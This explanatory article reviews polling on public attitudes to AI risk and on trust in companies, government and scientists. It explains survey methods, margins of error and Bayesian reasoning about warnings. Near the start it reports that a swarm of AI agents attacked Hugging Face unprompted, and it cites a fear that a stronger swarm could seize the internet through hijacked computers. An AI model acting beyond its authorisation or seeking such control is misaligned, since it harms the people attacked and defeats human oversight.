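# Institutional distrust and attitudes to AI risk across social groups

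## Trust, expertise and AI risk: the basic ideas

Public attitudes to the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) are beliefs about how much harm the technology could do and who ought to prevent it. Hardly anyone can check the technical claims. A nurse who hears that AI systems might escape human control has to decide whether to believe the person telling her, and most legislators are in the same position. Research on these attitudes is therefore largely about trust in the companies that build AI, governments, scientists, and party or church leaders.

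People interpreted one warning from September 2026 very differently. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, called on his industry to make its models more capable at a slower pace. He argued for this because AI was doing more and more of the work of building new AI, and because a swarm of AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) belonging to his rival OpenAI had attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, without being asked to. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the internet through a network of hijacked computers. He wanted outside evaluators inside every leading company, then agreed limits among companies in democratic countries, and eventually some coordination with authoritarian governments.

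Some readers took this as a scientist's alarm. According to The Indian Express' *Should frontier AI development slow down?*, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind agreed with Amodei, though they lead competing laboratories. David Krueger, an AI researcher at the University of Montreal, went much further in The Indian Express' *The AI safety debate* and demanded an indefinite international moratorium.

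Others saw a sales pitch. Anthropic seemed to be close to what might be the biggest stock-market flotation ever, as Hindustan Times' *Should Anthropic press pause on a potential $2trn IPO?* pointed out, and Serazio (2026), in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, argued that a warning of extinction also advertises the power of the product. (The flotation cuts both ways: Hindustan Times also reported that the warning might lower the price or delay the sale.)

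Still others saw the plan as a bid for power. Aidan Gomez, who runs the smaller AI company Cohere, called it "a cartel by any other name", and The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* made the same case at length. The Chinese newspaper Global Times, quoted in Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, saw a scheme to preserve American dominance. President Trump called fear of AI a "hoax" and asked when an industry's leaders had ever sought regulation that would bankrupt them. In response, The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI’s speed?* cited the economist George Stigler, who held that industries generally acquire the regulation they live under. This is usually called regulatory capture, meaning that regulation is shaped to serve the firms it is meant to restrain.

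In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, the blogger Scott Alexander (2026) rejects all the suspicious readings. He argues that researchers with no company ties are just as worried, and that the executives were giving the same warnings before they had companies. If he is right, that is good evidence of sincerity, but it doesn't show whether the proposed rules would favour Anthropic, since people can sincerely propose rules that benefit them.

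### Danger, testimony and action

Much of this quarrel becomes easier to follow once we separate three judgements:

- how dangerous AI is;
- who can be trusted to say how dangerous it is;
- who can be trusted to act on the danger, by building AI carefully or by regulating it.

People combine their answers in ways that a single scale from "worried" to "unworried" would hide. The Tribune's *Is Amodei’s call for an AI pause self-serving* welcomes the warning and takes the danger seriously, but objects to letting companies that profit from AI decide how much risk society should accept. Satya Nadella of Microsoft backed slower development and outside evaluators, but did not want a handful of companies to control the result. The investor David Sacks attacked Amodei's motives and told the companies that they could agree among themselves not to build superintelligence. Someone who thinks superintelligence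 is very dangerous could make the same argument.

Surveys often mix these judgements or leave one out. An early American study by Zhang and Dafoe (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence*, measured two of them separately. They surveyed 2,000 adults in June 2018, four years before ChatGPT, and asked separately how harmful AI might be, whom respondents trusted to develop it and whom they trusted to manage it. While 82% agreed that AI or robots need careful management, only 26% had at least a fair amount of confidence in the federal government to manage AI. Support for managing AI is therefore a poor guide to whom people want to manage it. Neither confidence question covered testimony. A respondent might believe a university researcher's warnings about AI and still not want universities to develop or manage it.

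A more recent survey has the opposite fault of combining distinct attitudes in a single score. *U.S. public attitudes on artificial intelligence* (Eom, Mackey and colleagues, 2026) scored 2,519 Americans on the "cultural authority of science", meaning their belief that science produces reliable knowledge, their willingness to defer to scientists in public decisions, and their confidence that science and technology benefit society. Support for AI research was much higher among high scorers (75%) than low scorers (50%). Perceived danger varied less, with 53% of low scorers, 44% of middle scorers and 48% of high scorers putting AI in the top two categories of risk to society. The components may have opposite effects, since belief in scientists' warnings should raise concern while confidence in technology should lower it, but this cannot be tested with a combined score.

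### Terms

**Institutional trust** is the expectation that a body such as a company, government or university will act competently and in the public's interest. People can trust an institution in one of these respects but not the other. Few of Amodei's critics doubt that Anthropic understands AI, but they doubt its motives, so further proof of technical skill would not reassure them. The American Conservative similarly objects to the funding and alleged Anthropic ties of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models and investigated the Hugging Face attack, rather than to the quality of its investigation. Someone who thinks a regulator is honest but incompetent has the opposite worry and needs evidence of its competence.

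**Existential risk** from AI is the possibility that advanced AI causes human extinction or a permanent, drastic loss of human control over the future. Present harms are those that AI already causes, such as biased decisions, surveillance and labour exploitation. A respondent who tells a pollster that AI is "very risky" may mean either of these, or the risk to her own job. Even answers to explicit questions can be hard to interpret. Zhang and Dafoe asked people how important it was to manage various problems, including a failure of critical AI systems that kills at least a tenth of humanity. Respondents rated this slightly less important than AI making decisions against its users' values. Zhang and Dafoe attribute the lower rating to respondents thinking the catastrophe was unlikely.

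An **expert consensus** is a view that a large majority of relevant specialists hold on a particular claim. People dispute how far one exists on AI risk. Alexander cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 researchers who had presented papers at large AI conferences. Of these researchers, 72% wanted safety research to have higher priority, and just over half gave at least a 10% chance to "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Many people would find that probability alarming, but neither figure means that most researchers expect a catastrophe.

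A **dissenting community** is a group with its own spokespeople and channels that rejects the prevailing view among experts or officials at the time. The label does not imply that the group is wrong, and whether it applies depends on whose view is used as the standard. When Trump calls the fear of AI a hoax, people who campaign for a moratorium dissent from the White House, whether or not experts agree with them.

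**Motivated reasoning** means seeking or weighing evidence to reach the conclusion one wants rather than the most accurate one. Psychologists call this identity-protective cognition when the aim is to stay in line with one's social group. Both differ from distrust, since it is sensible to discount a warning because the speaker has shares to sell. There is reason to suspect motivated reasoning when someone discounts only unwelcome claims, for instance Amodei's warning but not reassurance from Nvidia, which sells chips to the whole industry.

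**Polarisation** is a growing gap between groups' views. It can occur even when every group becomes more worried. For example, if concern rises from 40% to 65% in one party and from 40% to 50% in the other, a 15-point gap has opened between them. Groups can also polarise on one question but not on another. Eom and colleagues found that similar shares of Democrats (49%) and Republicans (47%) placed AI in the top two categories of risk to society, but 54% of Democrats and 45% of Republicans supported federal funding for AI research.

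### Who is who

The AI companies that matter most here are Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI), which compete to build the most capable models. Governments may promote AI, regulate it or both. In the United States, the federal government shares these roles with states such as California, which has its own AI law. Universities employ researchers whose salaries do not depend on an AI company, which is why Alexander relies on them. Campaign groups push for or against rules. One of the best known, the Future of Life Institute, published the 2023 open letter calling for a pause in AI development, and Musk signed it.

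Three communities have members across these institutions. The AI safety community consists of researchers, funders and campaigners who prioritize catastrophic risk from advanced AI. Many of them come from the rationalist movement, which promotes careful reasoning, or from effective altruism, which tries to work out how to do the most good. AI ethics researchers prioritize present harms. Accelerationists believe that faster AI development is good and that most safety regulation does harm. Many people in the dispute belong to none of these communities.

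### How to read polls and experiments

Most of the evidence on public attitudes comes from online surveys, and its reliability depends heavily on how the pollster found the respondents. To build a probability panel, the pollster draws addresses or telephone numbers at random from a list that covers nearly the whole population, then invites the people at those addresses or numbers to join. An opt-in sample consists of volunteers, who often join through an advertisement or a website that pays for completed surveys.

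Pew Research Center's *Comparing Two Types of Online Survey Samples* checked three opt-in samples and three panel samples against official statistics on 25 measures, such as receipt of food stamps. The opt-in samples were off by an average of 2.6 percentage points for people aged 65 and over, which was about as good as the panels, but by 11.2 points for those aged 18 to 29. The panels' average error was no more than 3.8 points for any age, education or ethnic group.

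The most likely cause is "bogus respondents", who click through for the reward, tend to answer yes, and often claim to be young or Hispanic. Pew Research Center's *Online opt-in polls can produce misleading results* reports that in one opt-in survey, 12% of adults under 30 said they were licensed to operate a nuclear submarine. Its main subject is an opt-in poll in which 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust was a myth. When Pew put the same question to its probability panel, the figure was 3%.

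This problem is not a reason to dismiss every opt-in poll. The political scientist John Sides (2024), in *A viral poll result got debunked. People are learning the wrong lesson*, points out that opt-in polls did better than probability polls in the 2020 presidential election, and that YouGov, the firm behind the Holocaust question, is one of the better opt-in pollsters. Zhang and Dafoe also used YouGov. Opt-in polls are most likely to mislead when they measure rare opinions or survey young people. Both risks would apply to a startling figure for how many people in their twenties expect AI to wipe out humanity. Eom and colleagues found that 57% of people aged 18 to 25, compared with 44% of those over 65, see high risk to society. This finding also calls for some caution, because they do not explain how their survey firm recruited its respondents.

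Question wording also affects answers, though not always. People with no settled opinion tend to agree with whatever statement a pollster reads, so agree/disagree questions inflate agreement. In the survey by Eom and colleagues, 70% agreed that AI in science and technology will have unintended outcomes that are harmful, and 52% that it will have unintended outcomes that are valuable. At least a fifth must have agreed with both. Those answers are consistent, but a headline reporting only one would mislead. The result also depends on how answers are grouped. While 49% put AI in the top two of five categories of risk to society, the figure rises to 86% if "somewhat risky" is included. By contrast, when Zhang and Dafoe randomly varied whether a statement about careful management referred to AI, robots or both, they detected no difference in the answers.

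An ordinary survey can show that two attitudes are correlated, but not why. Suppose people who distrust technology companies also rate AI as more dangerous. Their distrust may have made them fear AI, their fear of AI may have made them distrust the companies, or something else, such as losing a job to software, may have caused both. Researchers can adjust statistically for factors such as age, income or education, but only for those they measured.

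A randomised experiment avoids this problem. Researchers randomly assign people to read different messages, so that the groups are alike on average in everything else, and compare their answers. Zhang and Dafoe used this method with short articles about an AI arms race between the United States and China. An article that called for heavy American investment changed little, and so did one that appealed to common humanity with a quotation from the physicist Stephen Hawking. An article on the risk of catastrophic war, with a quotation from Musk, slightly lowered support for military AI. Random assignment makes it reasonable to attribute that change to the article, at least for the few minutes the survey lasted. But each message had a different speaker, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the argument from the effect of the speaker. Measuring trust in a messenger requires an experiment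 that keeps the wording the same and varies only the speaker.

### Margins of error

Finally, there is chance. A margin of error of 3 points means that, if pollsters ran the same survey 100 times, about 95 of the results would fall within 3 points of the true figure. For a simple random sample of n people, of whom a share p give a certain answer, the margin is

1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n).

The calculation assumes random selection, which is why some opt-in polls report no margin at all.

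The margin of error reported with a poll normally applies to the whole sample, and the margins for groups within it are wider. Pew Research Center's *5 key things to know about the margin of error* gives the example of a sample of 1,067 people with a margin of 3 percentage points. For the sample's roughly 160 Hispanic respondents, the margin is 8 points.

The margin of error for the difference between two groups is larger than the margin for either group, because both figures can be off, and in opposite directions. Suppose a poll samples 400 Democrats and 400 Republicans, with answers near 50% in each party. The margin for either party is 1.96 × √(0.25/400), or about 5 points, while the margin for the difference between them is 1.96 × √(0.25/400 + 0.25/400), or about 7 points. If 53% of one party and 47% of the other call AI dangerous, the 6-point gap may be due to chance. The margin for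 all 800 respondents together is only 3.5 points, and judging the gap by that figure would wrongly rule out chance. Pew's rule of thumb is to double the margin, but that applies to two rival answers within one sample, where a point gained by one is often a point lost by the other. For separate groups like these, the factor is about 1.4. Weighting, which counts some respondents more heavily so that the sample resembles the population, usually widens all these margins.

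Polarisation is harder still to establish because it is a change in the gap between two parties, which takes four estimates, one for each party before and after. With 400 people from each party in each poll, the margin of error on that change is about 10 points. The gap could therefore appear to grow from 2 points to 9 between two polls even if there had been no polarisation. A run of polls that all point the same way is much better evidence than any single pair.

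## Whom people trust on AI, group by group

Washington AI Network's *New Survey on AI of 1,500+ U.S. Adults Finds a Sharp Divide* (2026) gives the most direct recent ranking of whom Americans trust to make decisions about AI. The Network, a bipartisan forum for companies, officials, academics and civil society, ran the survey with the polling company Morning Consult, which questioned 1,501 adults online in late May 2026. Independent scientists came first, with 54% of respondents trusting them "a lot" or "some", followed by the general public (47%), state governments (41%) and Congress (36%). Only 13% trusted the chief executives of AI companies "a lot", and 34% trusted them "not at all".

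The published figures don't show whether chief executives are trusted least. For the other four, the Network appears to have added the "a lot" and "some" answers together. For chief executives it gave only the two extremes, which leaves 53% of respondents who gave another answer. If 24 of those 53 percentage points were "some" answers, chief executives would score 37%, higher than Congress. The figures do show that outright distrust of chief executives is common.

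The order of the other four is firmer because they are 5 to 7 points apart, more than the 3 or 4 points that chance could easily produce in a sample of this size. Scientists may owe part of their lead to the word "independent", which implies that they have no stake in the outcome, whereas many leading AI researchers work for the companies. Even with that wording, nearly half of respondents did not express "some" trust in these scientists.

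The Network published the results on the day of its AI Honors gala, whose sponsors included Anthropic, Amazon, Microsoft and Nvidia. It does not say that they paid for the survey, and it would be unlikely to publicise that a third of the public has no trust in AI executives if it had designed the poll to flatter them. Still, its figures may be somewhat more favourable to the industry than those of other pollsters. The Network found 47% against and 34% in favour of AI data centres, before respondents heard about possible benefits to the community. Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a telephone poll of 1,397 randomly dialled adults two months earlier, found 65% opposed to a data centre in their own community and 24% in favour. The Network offers its full results only to journalists, so most readers cannot tell whether the wording or the sample explains the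 difference.

### Companies and government

Other national polls from 2026 covered companies and government but not scientists, so they are useful for checking only the lower part of the ranking. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) surveyed 5,119 members of its probability panel in February. It found that 67% had little or no confidence in the federal government to regulate AI effectively, and 59% had little or no confidence in American companies to develop and use it responsibly. Companies do slightly better than government by this measure. But when the Washington AI Network asked whose judgement people would trust more on AI regulation, 34% chose their own member of Congress and 26% chose an AI company's chief executive.

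These results are compatible, because someone can doubt that Congress is able to regulate AI and still not want the companies to do it instead. Polls later in the year also suggest that people want government involved more than they expect it to succeed. The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* reports a September Reuters/Ipsos poll of 1,277 adults, in which 73% worried that AI companies had not gone far enough to prevent serious harm and most wanted federal officials to play a major role in setting safety standards. Yet in May, two-thirds of respondents to a CBS News poll thought that government policy would probably or certainly not ensure appropriate use of AI. People also want companies involved. In CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), a September survey of 2,051 adults, respondents gave companies and government joint responsibility for managing AI.

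Few people trust companies on AI, but how few depends on what the companies are being trusted to do. In Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), a survey with Bentley University, 27% trusted businesses "a lot" or "some" to use AI responsibly. That question covers any business that uses AI, including banks and shops, not only the firms that build it. Common Dreams' *Majority of Democrats, Independents Want Leaders to Fight GOP Attacks* (2025) reports that only 8% of Democrats, 9% of independents and 18% of Republicans trusted companies to "adequately prioritize safety". Demand Progress, the group behind that poll of 2,257 likely voters, was campaigning against a ban on state AI laws, so its low figures deserve the same caution as the Network's.

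Many people have no settled answer. When Quinnipiac asked whether the people and organisations leading AI development represent the respondent's interests, 5% said yes, 47% said no and 46% said they did not know enough to say. The Network asked respondents to choose between the chief executive and the member of Congress, and 40% answered "not sure", more than chose either one.

### Trust and harm since 2025

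Gallup's figure for trust in business has fallen 4 points from 31% in 2025, but it remains above its 2023 and 2024 levels. Pew's figure for lack of confidence in companies was 59% in both 2024 and 2026, because Democrats lost confidence while Republicans gained it.

Beliefs about harm have moved further. The share of Americans who told Gallup that AI does more harm than good rose from 31% in 2025 to 39% in 2026, back near its 2023 level of 40%. Quinnipiac, which asked about people's day-to-day lives, found a similar rise over roughly the same period, from 44% to 55%.

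The gap between Gallup's 39% and Quinnipiac's 55% is probably due in large part to the answer options. Gallup let people say that AI does equal amounts of harm and good, and 52% did. Quinnipiac offered only more good or more harm. The same thing happens with questions about AI's effect on society. In Pew's survey, which offered "equally positive and negative" as an option, 40% expected AI to have a negative effect on society over the next 20 years. By the autumn, The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* reported 57% from an ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos poll in which nearly everyone chose "good" or "bad". Comparing these figures by date could therefore give a false impression of a surge in alarm.

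### Which divides concern risk, trust or rules

The party divide gets the most attention. The University of Wisconsin–Madison survey by Eom and colleagues found that Democrats and Republicans hardly differed on perceived risk in October 2025, and independents were similar, at just under 50%. Eom and colleagues add that the parties do differ over whether scientists keep the public's interests in mind, but they give no figure. If they are right, scientists' first place in the national ranking may hide a partisan split.

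Two more surveys are useful for the other divides. For its *AI Adoption Report* (2026), NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, asked 1,090 members of its AmeriSpeak panel in November 2025 how much they trusted the information AI provides. Half had "some" or "a lot" of trust. YouGov (2026) questioned 1,099 citizens from its opt-in panel around the start of April and is the only one of these pollsters to give separate figures for Black Americans.

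| Divide | Attitude and answer | All adults | By group | Gap in points | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age | Risk: AI will have a negative effect on society | 40% | 48% under 30; 37% aged 50 and over | 11 | Pew Research Center |
| Age | Trust: businesses will use AI responsibly | 27% | 20% aged 18–29 | 7 below all adults | Gallup |
| Age | Rules: AI needs more regulation | 75% | 68% under 30; 83% aged 65 and over | 15 | YouGov |
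| Education | Risk: AI is in the top two categories of risk to society | 49% | 48% high school or less; 48% with a degree | 0 | Eom and colleagues |
| Education | Trust: in information from AI | 50% | 41% high school or less; 61% with a degree | 20 | NORC |
| Education | Rules: government does too little | 74% | 71% without a degree; 80% with one | 9 | Quinnipiac University |
| Income | Risk: AI will do more harm than good in daily life | 55% | 60% under $50,000; 41% over $200,000 | 19 | Quinnipiac University |
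| Income | Trust: in information from AI | 50% | 35% under $30,000; 58% at $100,000 or more | 23 | NORC |
| Income | Rules: government does too little | 74% | 74% under $50,000; 75% over $200,000 | 1 | Quinnipiac University |
| Gender | Risk: very concerned about AI | 38% | 32% of men; 44% of women | 12 | Quinnipiac University |
| Gender | Trust: in information from AI | 50% | 54% of men; 46% of women | 8 | NORC |
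| Gender | Rules: government does too little | 74% | 72% of men; 75% of women | 3 | Quinnipiac University |
| Race | Risk: AI will have a negative effect on society | 46% | 48% White; 39% Hispanic; 30% Black | 18 | YouGov |
| Race | Trust: in information from AI | 50% | No difference found | – | NORC |
| Race | Rules: AI needs more regulation | 75% | 78% Hispanic; 77% White; 63% Black | 15 | YouGov |
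| Use | Risk: AI will make society worse | 54% | 31% of daily users; 65% of never-users | 34 | NORC |
| Use | Trust: in information from AI | 50% | 80% of daily users; 20% of never-users | 60 | NORC |
| Use | Trust: a chief executive over one's own member of Congress | 26% | 44% of heavy users; about 22% of everyone else | 22 | Washington AI Network |

Most of the trust figures measure trust in AI's answers, because pollsters rarely publish breakdowns of trust in companies or government by education, income or race. People can have one kind of trust without the other. For example, a lawyer may rely on a chatbot's summaries every day but think the company that makes it is reckless.

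Support for rules varies least. Majorities of every group in the table want more regulation, whether they fear AI or not. (The overall level depends on the question. In Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge*, 59% favoured stricter government oversight.)

### Age

Young adults use AI more than older adults do and expect more harm from it. Pew found that adults under 50 were twice as likely as older people to use ChatGPT, yet those under 30 were the most likely to expect AI to have a negative effect on society. Gallup found the same pattern, and a sharp rise in concern among people aged 18 to 29. The share of them who say AI does more harm than good rose from 27% in 2024 to 36% in 2025 and 47% in 2026. Between 2025 and 2026, their trust in businesses to use AI responsibly fell from 30% to 20%, and the share with no trust at all rose from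 29% to 41%. In the ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos poll, 65% of people under 30 called AI bad for society, compared with 53% of those aged 40 and over. An AP-NORC poll described in Boston 25 News' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* also found more concern among people under 30 than among those over 60.

Some polls find little or no difference by age. Quinnipiac found almost the same level of concern in every generation under about 80, and CBS News concluded that views do not closely follow age. YouGov found under-30s no more negative about AI's effect on society than people over 65, though opt-in panels like YouGov's are least accurate for young people. On balance, the evidence favours a real age gap of roughly 10 points when the question is about society.

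Polls conflict on whether fear for jobs explains the age gap. In Quinnipiac's poll, Generation Z (the youngest adults, born from 1997 onwards) was the most likely to expect fewer jobs, at 81% compared with 66% of baby boomers. In Gallup's, 75% of people aged 18 to 29 expected fewer jobs, below the national figure of 79%. Fear of extinction doesn't explain the gap either. In YouGov's survey, 43% of under-30s and 44% of people over 65 were at least somewhat concerned that AI will end the human race.

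Young people are also no keener on regulation than older people. Quinnipiac found that 78% of Generation Z and 74% of baby boomers thought the government was doing too little to regulate AI, a difference that could be due to chance. YouGov found more support for regulation among older people.

### Education and income

Education has almost no effect on how risky people think AI is for society, but it has a large effect on how much they trust information from AI. NORC found a 20-point difference between graduates and people who did not go beyond high school. In Quinnipiac's poll, 32% of people without a degree said they could "hardly ever" trust information from AI, compared with 19% of graduates. Eom and colleagues found a similar pattern in support for industry funding of AI research, which was 61% among graduates and 39% among people with a high school education or less.

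Graduates are nonetheless critical of the people in charge. In Quinnipiac's poll, 54% of them said that those leading AI development do not represent their interests, against 43% of people without a degree. Graduates were also more likely to think the government does too little. Part of the difference is that graduates are more willing to give an opinion. Half of those without a degree said they did not know enough about AI's leaders to answer. Among those who gave an opinion, about nine in ten in both groups felt unrepresented.

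Income affects attitudes to AI much as education does, but it also affects how much people expect to gain. Two-thirds of Quinnipiac's respondents with household incomes above $200,000 thought AI would do more good than harm in health care, compared with a third of those below $50,000. Richer people may be right in their own case, since they are better placed to profit from AI and less likely to lose by it. Their optimism makes little difference to support for regulation, which is equal among rich and poor. In the ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos poll, similar majorities at every income level also saw a high risk that AI will increase inequality.

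### Gender

Women expect more harm from AI than men do. In Quinnipiac's poll, 61% of women and 49% of men thought AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives, and the gap was wider for health care, at 53% to 36%. Eom and colleagues found a smaller difference on risk to society, 51% to 45%. In August 2025, NORC found women and men equally likely to expect AI to make society worse. By November, women had become more pessimistic and men had not, leaving a 10-point gap. Each wave had about 1,100 respondents, so that change could be partly noise.

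In YouGov's polling, women and men are about equally concerned about AI ending the human race (46% and 45%), and 76% of each want more regulation. So the gender divide is over everyday harm and, to a lesser degree, trust in AI's answers.

### Race

The evidence on race is limited. Neither Quinnipiac nor Eom and colleagues published results by race. NORC found no difference in trust, but it divided respondents into Hispanic, non-Hispanic White and "other", which combines Black and Asian Americans.

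YouGov's results are more striking, but they rest on only 141 Black and 156 Hispanic respondents. Black respondents were 18 points less likely than White ones to expect AI to have negative effects on society and 14 points less likely to want more regulation. Both gaps exceed the margin of error for a difference between these two groups, which is about 11 points if weighting widens it as much as it does for the whole sample. The differences may well be real, but they need confirmation from a bigger probability sample.

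25% of Black and 27% of Hispanic respondents were "very concerned" about extinction, compared with 14% of White respondents. Including those who were "somewhat concerned", the shares are similar, at 45%, 47% and 43%. The difference, if real, is in the intensity of concern. It also shows that fear of extinction and a general dislike of AI need not go together, since Black respondents feared extinction more but disliked AI less.

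### Frequency of use

The largest divide is between people who use AI daily and people who never use it. NORC found that trust in information from AI rises from 20% among non-users to 56% among occasional users, 73% among weekly users and 80% among daily users. Expectations for society also rise with use.

According to the Washington AI Network, the divide extends to who should decide. It looked at the 18% of respondents who use AI several times a day and found that, on AI regulation, they would trust a chief executive over their own member of Congress by 44% to 34%, which reverses the national result. But 18% of the sample is only about 270 people. For two rival answers with shares p₁ and p₂ among n people, the margin of error on the lead is

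1.96 × √((p₁ + p₂ − (p₁ − p₂)²)/n),

which here gives between 10 and 11 points before any allowance for weighting. The lead is 10 points, so chance might account for it.

It is much more certain that heavy users trust chief executives more than other people do. The national figures imply that among everyone else, about 22% chose the chief executive, 34% the member of Congress and 44% neither. Heavy users were far less likely to be unsure (22%) and correspondingly more likely to choose the chief executive. They chose the member of Congress exactly as often as everyone else, so it would be wrong to say they have lost faith in Congress.

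The Network goes further and claims that the country splits by heavy use rather than by party or age. Pew's 11-point age gap counts against this, and so does Quinnipiac's finding that 88% of Democrats but 59% of Republicans think the government does too little to regulate AI.

If using AI leads people to trust it, AI companies can expect to gain trust as adoption spreads, but if trust comes first, the remaining non-users are the people least likely to change their minds. NORC suggests that use and trust reinforce each other. This is plausible, but both surveys asked people about use and trust at a single moment, so they cannot show which comes first. People may come to trust AI because it has worked well for them, avoid it because they distrusted it from the start, or give it up after a bad experience.

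People's circumstances could also lead them both to use AI and to trust technology executives. In Quinnipiac's poll, 62% of workers with household incomes above $200,000 used AI in their jobs, compared with 11% of those below $50,000. A well-paid consultant might use AI because her employer expects it and trust technology executives because she works with them. Bogus respondents who answer yes to everything could also create such a link in an online poll. They can't fully explain it, because NORC found an even larger gap with a probability panel, but they may inflate the Network's figures.

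Other comparisons suggest that familiarity with AI does not necessarily increase trust. Young adults are the heaviest users and trust business less than the public as a whole. In Quinnipiac's poll, 50% of people who said they knew "a great deal" about AI were very concerned about it, compared with 31% of those who said they knew "hardly anything". The first group was also more likely to say that AI's leaders did not represent their interests, by 64% to 29%. Knowing about AI is not the same as using it, and people may overrate their knowledge, but those who said they knew a great deal surely have some familiarity with it.

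Trends over time also do not show whether using AI affects trust in it. Between April 2025 and March 2026, the share of Quinnipiac's respondents who had never used AI fell from 33% to 27%, while trust in its information hardly changed. Even if trust among these new users had risen from 20% to 56%, the levels NORC found among never-users and occasional users, overall trust would have risen by only about 2 points (0.06 × 36), too little for the poll to detect. To measure the effect of use, researchers would have to follow the same people as they take up AI or give it up, or assign access to it at random.

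## How trust changes the perception of risk

People who use AI every day can judge it partly by its results, but nobody can judge a future system that way, and most people cannot assess the research on it. Studies of older hazards suggest that people who cannot assess a hazard themselves judge whoever manages it, such as the company that runs a chemical plant and the agency that inspects the plant.

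*Perception of Hazards* (Siegrist and Cvetkovich, 2000) starts from evidence that people's trust in those who manage a hazard is strongly correlated with how they rate its risks and benefits. It proposes that this correlation holds only for hazards people know little about. An experienced cyclist knows from her own rides how dangerous a road is, whatever she thinks of the transport ministry. If a chemical plant opens nearby, she has to judge its risks mostly by how much she trusts its owners and inspectors. Siegrist and Cvetkovich tested the proposal on 91 students at an American university, and the students' answers were consistent with it.

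That group is small and unrepresentative, and the theory has critics. In *Trust and Risk Perception*, Siegrist (2019) acknowledges that researchers have often questioned the importance of trust, and argues that its form matters too.

People seem to know little about AI, as the theory requires. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, asked 14,239 people in seven countries to pick out an AI application, an AI company and a feared consequence of AI from short lists, and only 23% got all three right. A review of 251 studies by Biały, Elliot and Meckin (2025), in *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors*, found that trust in institutions can substitute for confidence in AI itself. For instance, a patient may accept an AI diagnosis because she trusts her health service. But almost none of those studies dealt with artificial general intelligence (AI that can match people across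 most intellectual work), so applying the theory to fears of extinction is an extrapolation.

### Why trust is easier to lose than to gain

The psychologist Paul Slovic argued that people lose trust in those who manage a hazard much faster than they gain it. One reason is that failures are visible events, while success often means that nothing happens.

It can be rational to lose trust faster than one gains it. Suppose a resident thinks it equally likely that a plant's managers are careful or careless. She believes careful managers have a 1% chance of an accident each year and careless ones a 10% chance. After a year without an accident, her confidence that the managers are careful rises only from 50% to 52%, because even careless managers usually get through a year without one. If there is an accident that year instead, her confidence falls to 9%. It would then take about 24 years without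 another accident to return to 50%.

On this reasoning, an incident like the attack on Hugging Face could outweigh a long stretch of uneventful service. But the example assumes that the managers stay the same, and a new regulator or a change of leadership could restore trust faster.

### One warning, two listeners

AI companies manage the hazard and are also a leading source of warnings and reassurance about it. How much a warning should change a listener's mind depends on how likely the source would be to give it even if there were no danger. Bayes's theorem, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, makes this exact. Let p be the listener's prior belief that the danger is real, a the chance that the source warns if it is real, and b the chance that the source warns if it is not. After the warning, the listener's belief should be

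p·a / (p·a + (1 − p)·b).

The numerator is the probability that the danger is real and the source warns of it. The denominator is that probability plus the probability of a false alarm.

Two listeners both start with a belief of p = 0.2 that a risk is real, and both put the chance that a source would warn of a real risk at a = 0.8. They differ on b, the chance that it would give the same warning if the risk were not real. One thinks the source is disinterested and sets b at 0.1, so her belief rises to 0.16/(0.16 + 0.08), or 67%. The other thinks the source profits from alarm and sets b at 0.6, so his belief rises only to 0.16/(0.16 + 0.48), or 25%. Their beliefs now differ by 42 percentage points, although they heard the same warning and both reasoned correctly.

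The effect of a warning about AI depends on how much more likely people think the source is to give it if the danger is real than if it isn't. Someone who thinks a warning is eight times as likely if the danger is real will respond to it more strongly than someone who thinks it is only a third more likely. If people think the warning is equally likely either way, it has no effect. This can happen because of ignorance as well as greed, since a source that cannot tell whether AI is dangerous will warn equally often whether or not it is.

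He would need more than seven independent warnings of this quality to reach 67%. Warnings from several AI companies with the same commercial motive are not independent, so a joint statement by their executives might barely change his view. A warning that cost the company a lot of money would change it more, because he would not expect one from a company that only wanted attention.

People who distrust a company may be less worried than others after it warns of a danger, but more worried after it offers reassurance. Suppose two people each think there is a 20% chance that a company's system is dangerous, and the company then announces that the system is safe. The first person trusts the company. She thinks there is a 90% chance that it would announce this if the system were safe and a 20% chance if it were dangerous, so her estimate of the danger falls to about 5%. The second person distrusts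 the company and expects the announcement in either case, so his estimate stays at 20%.

Distrust can also raise p itself, which is the effect risk research describes. If he thinks AI companies are careless, he might start at 50% rather than 20%. The warning then takes him to 57%. He is now fairly worried, but little of his worry comes from the warning. Researchers who polled him only afterwards could not tell whether it came from the warning or from his distrust.

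The formula takes b as given, so a listener who sets it high because he dislikes the conclusion can do the arithmetic correctly and still reason badly.

### Two pulls on the demand for rules

Distrust of AI companies should make AI seem more dangerous and so increase demand for rules. Distrust of government should reduce that demand, because people who think regulators are incompetent or corrupt have little reason to ask them for protection.

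In *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds*, Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues (2025) examined both ideas using a summer 2023 survey of 1,099 American adults. They measured perceived risk by averaging respondents' agreement with four statements: that AI is likely to cause human extinction, and that it may harm the respondent, other Americans and future generations. They also measured support for slowing AI development and for bans on AI smarter than humans, data centres large enough to train it, and sentient AI.

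People who trusted AI companies more tended to see less risk, with a correlation of −0.39 (0 would mean no relationship and −1 a perfect inverse one). The correlation for trust in governments was −0.31.

Bullock and colleagues then estimated how each kind of trust relates to support for rules, holding the other kinds constant and adjusting for traits such as age and political orientation. They report the results in standard deviations, which measure how widely answers vary. Trust in government that was one standard deviation higher went with 0.23 standard deviations more support for slowing AI, while the same difference in trust in companies went with 0.27 less. For bans, the figures were 0.20 more and 0.11 less.

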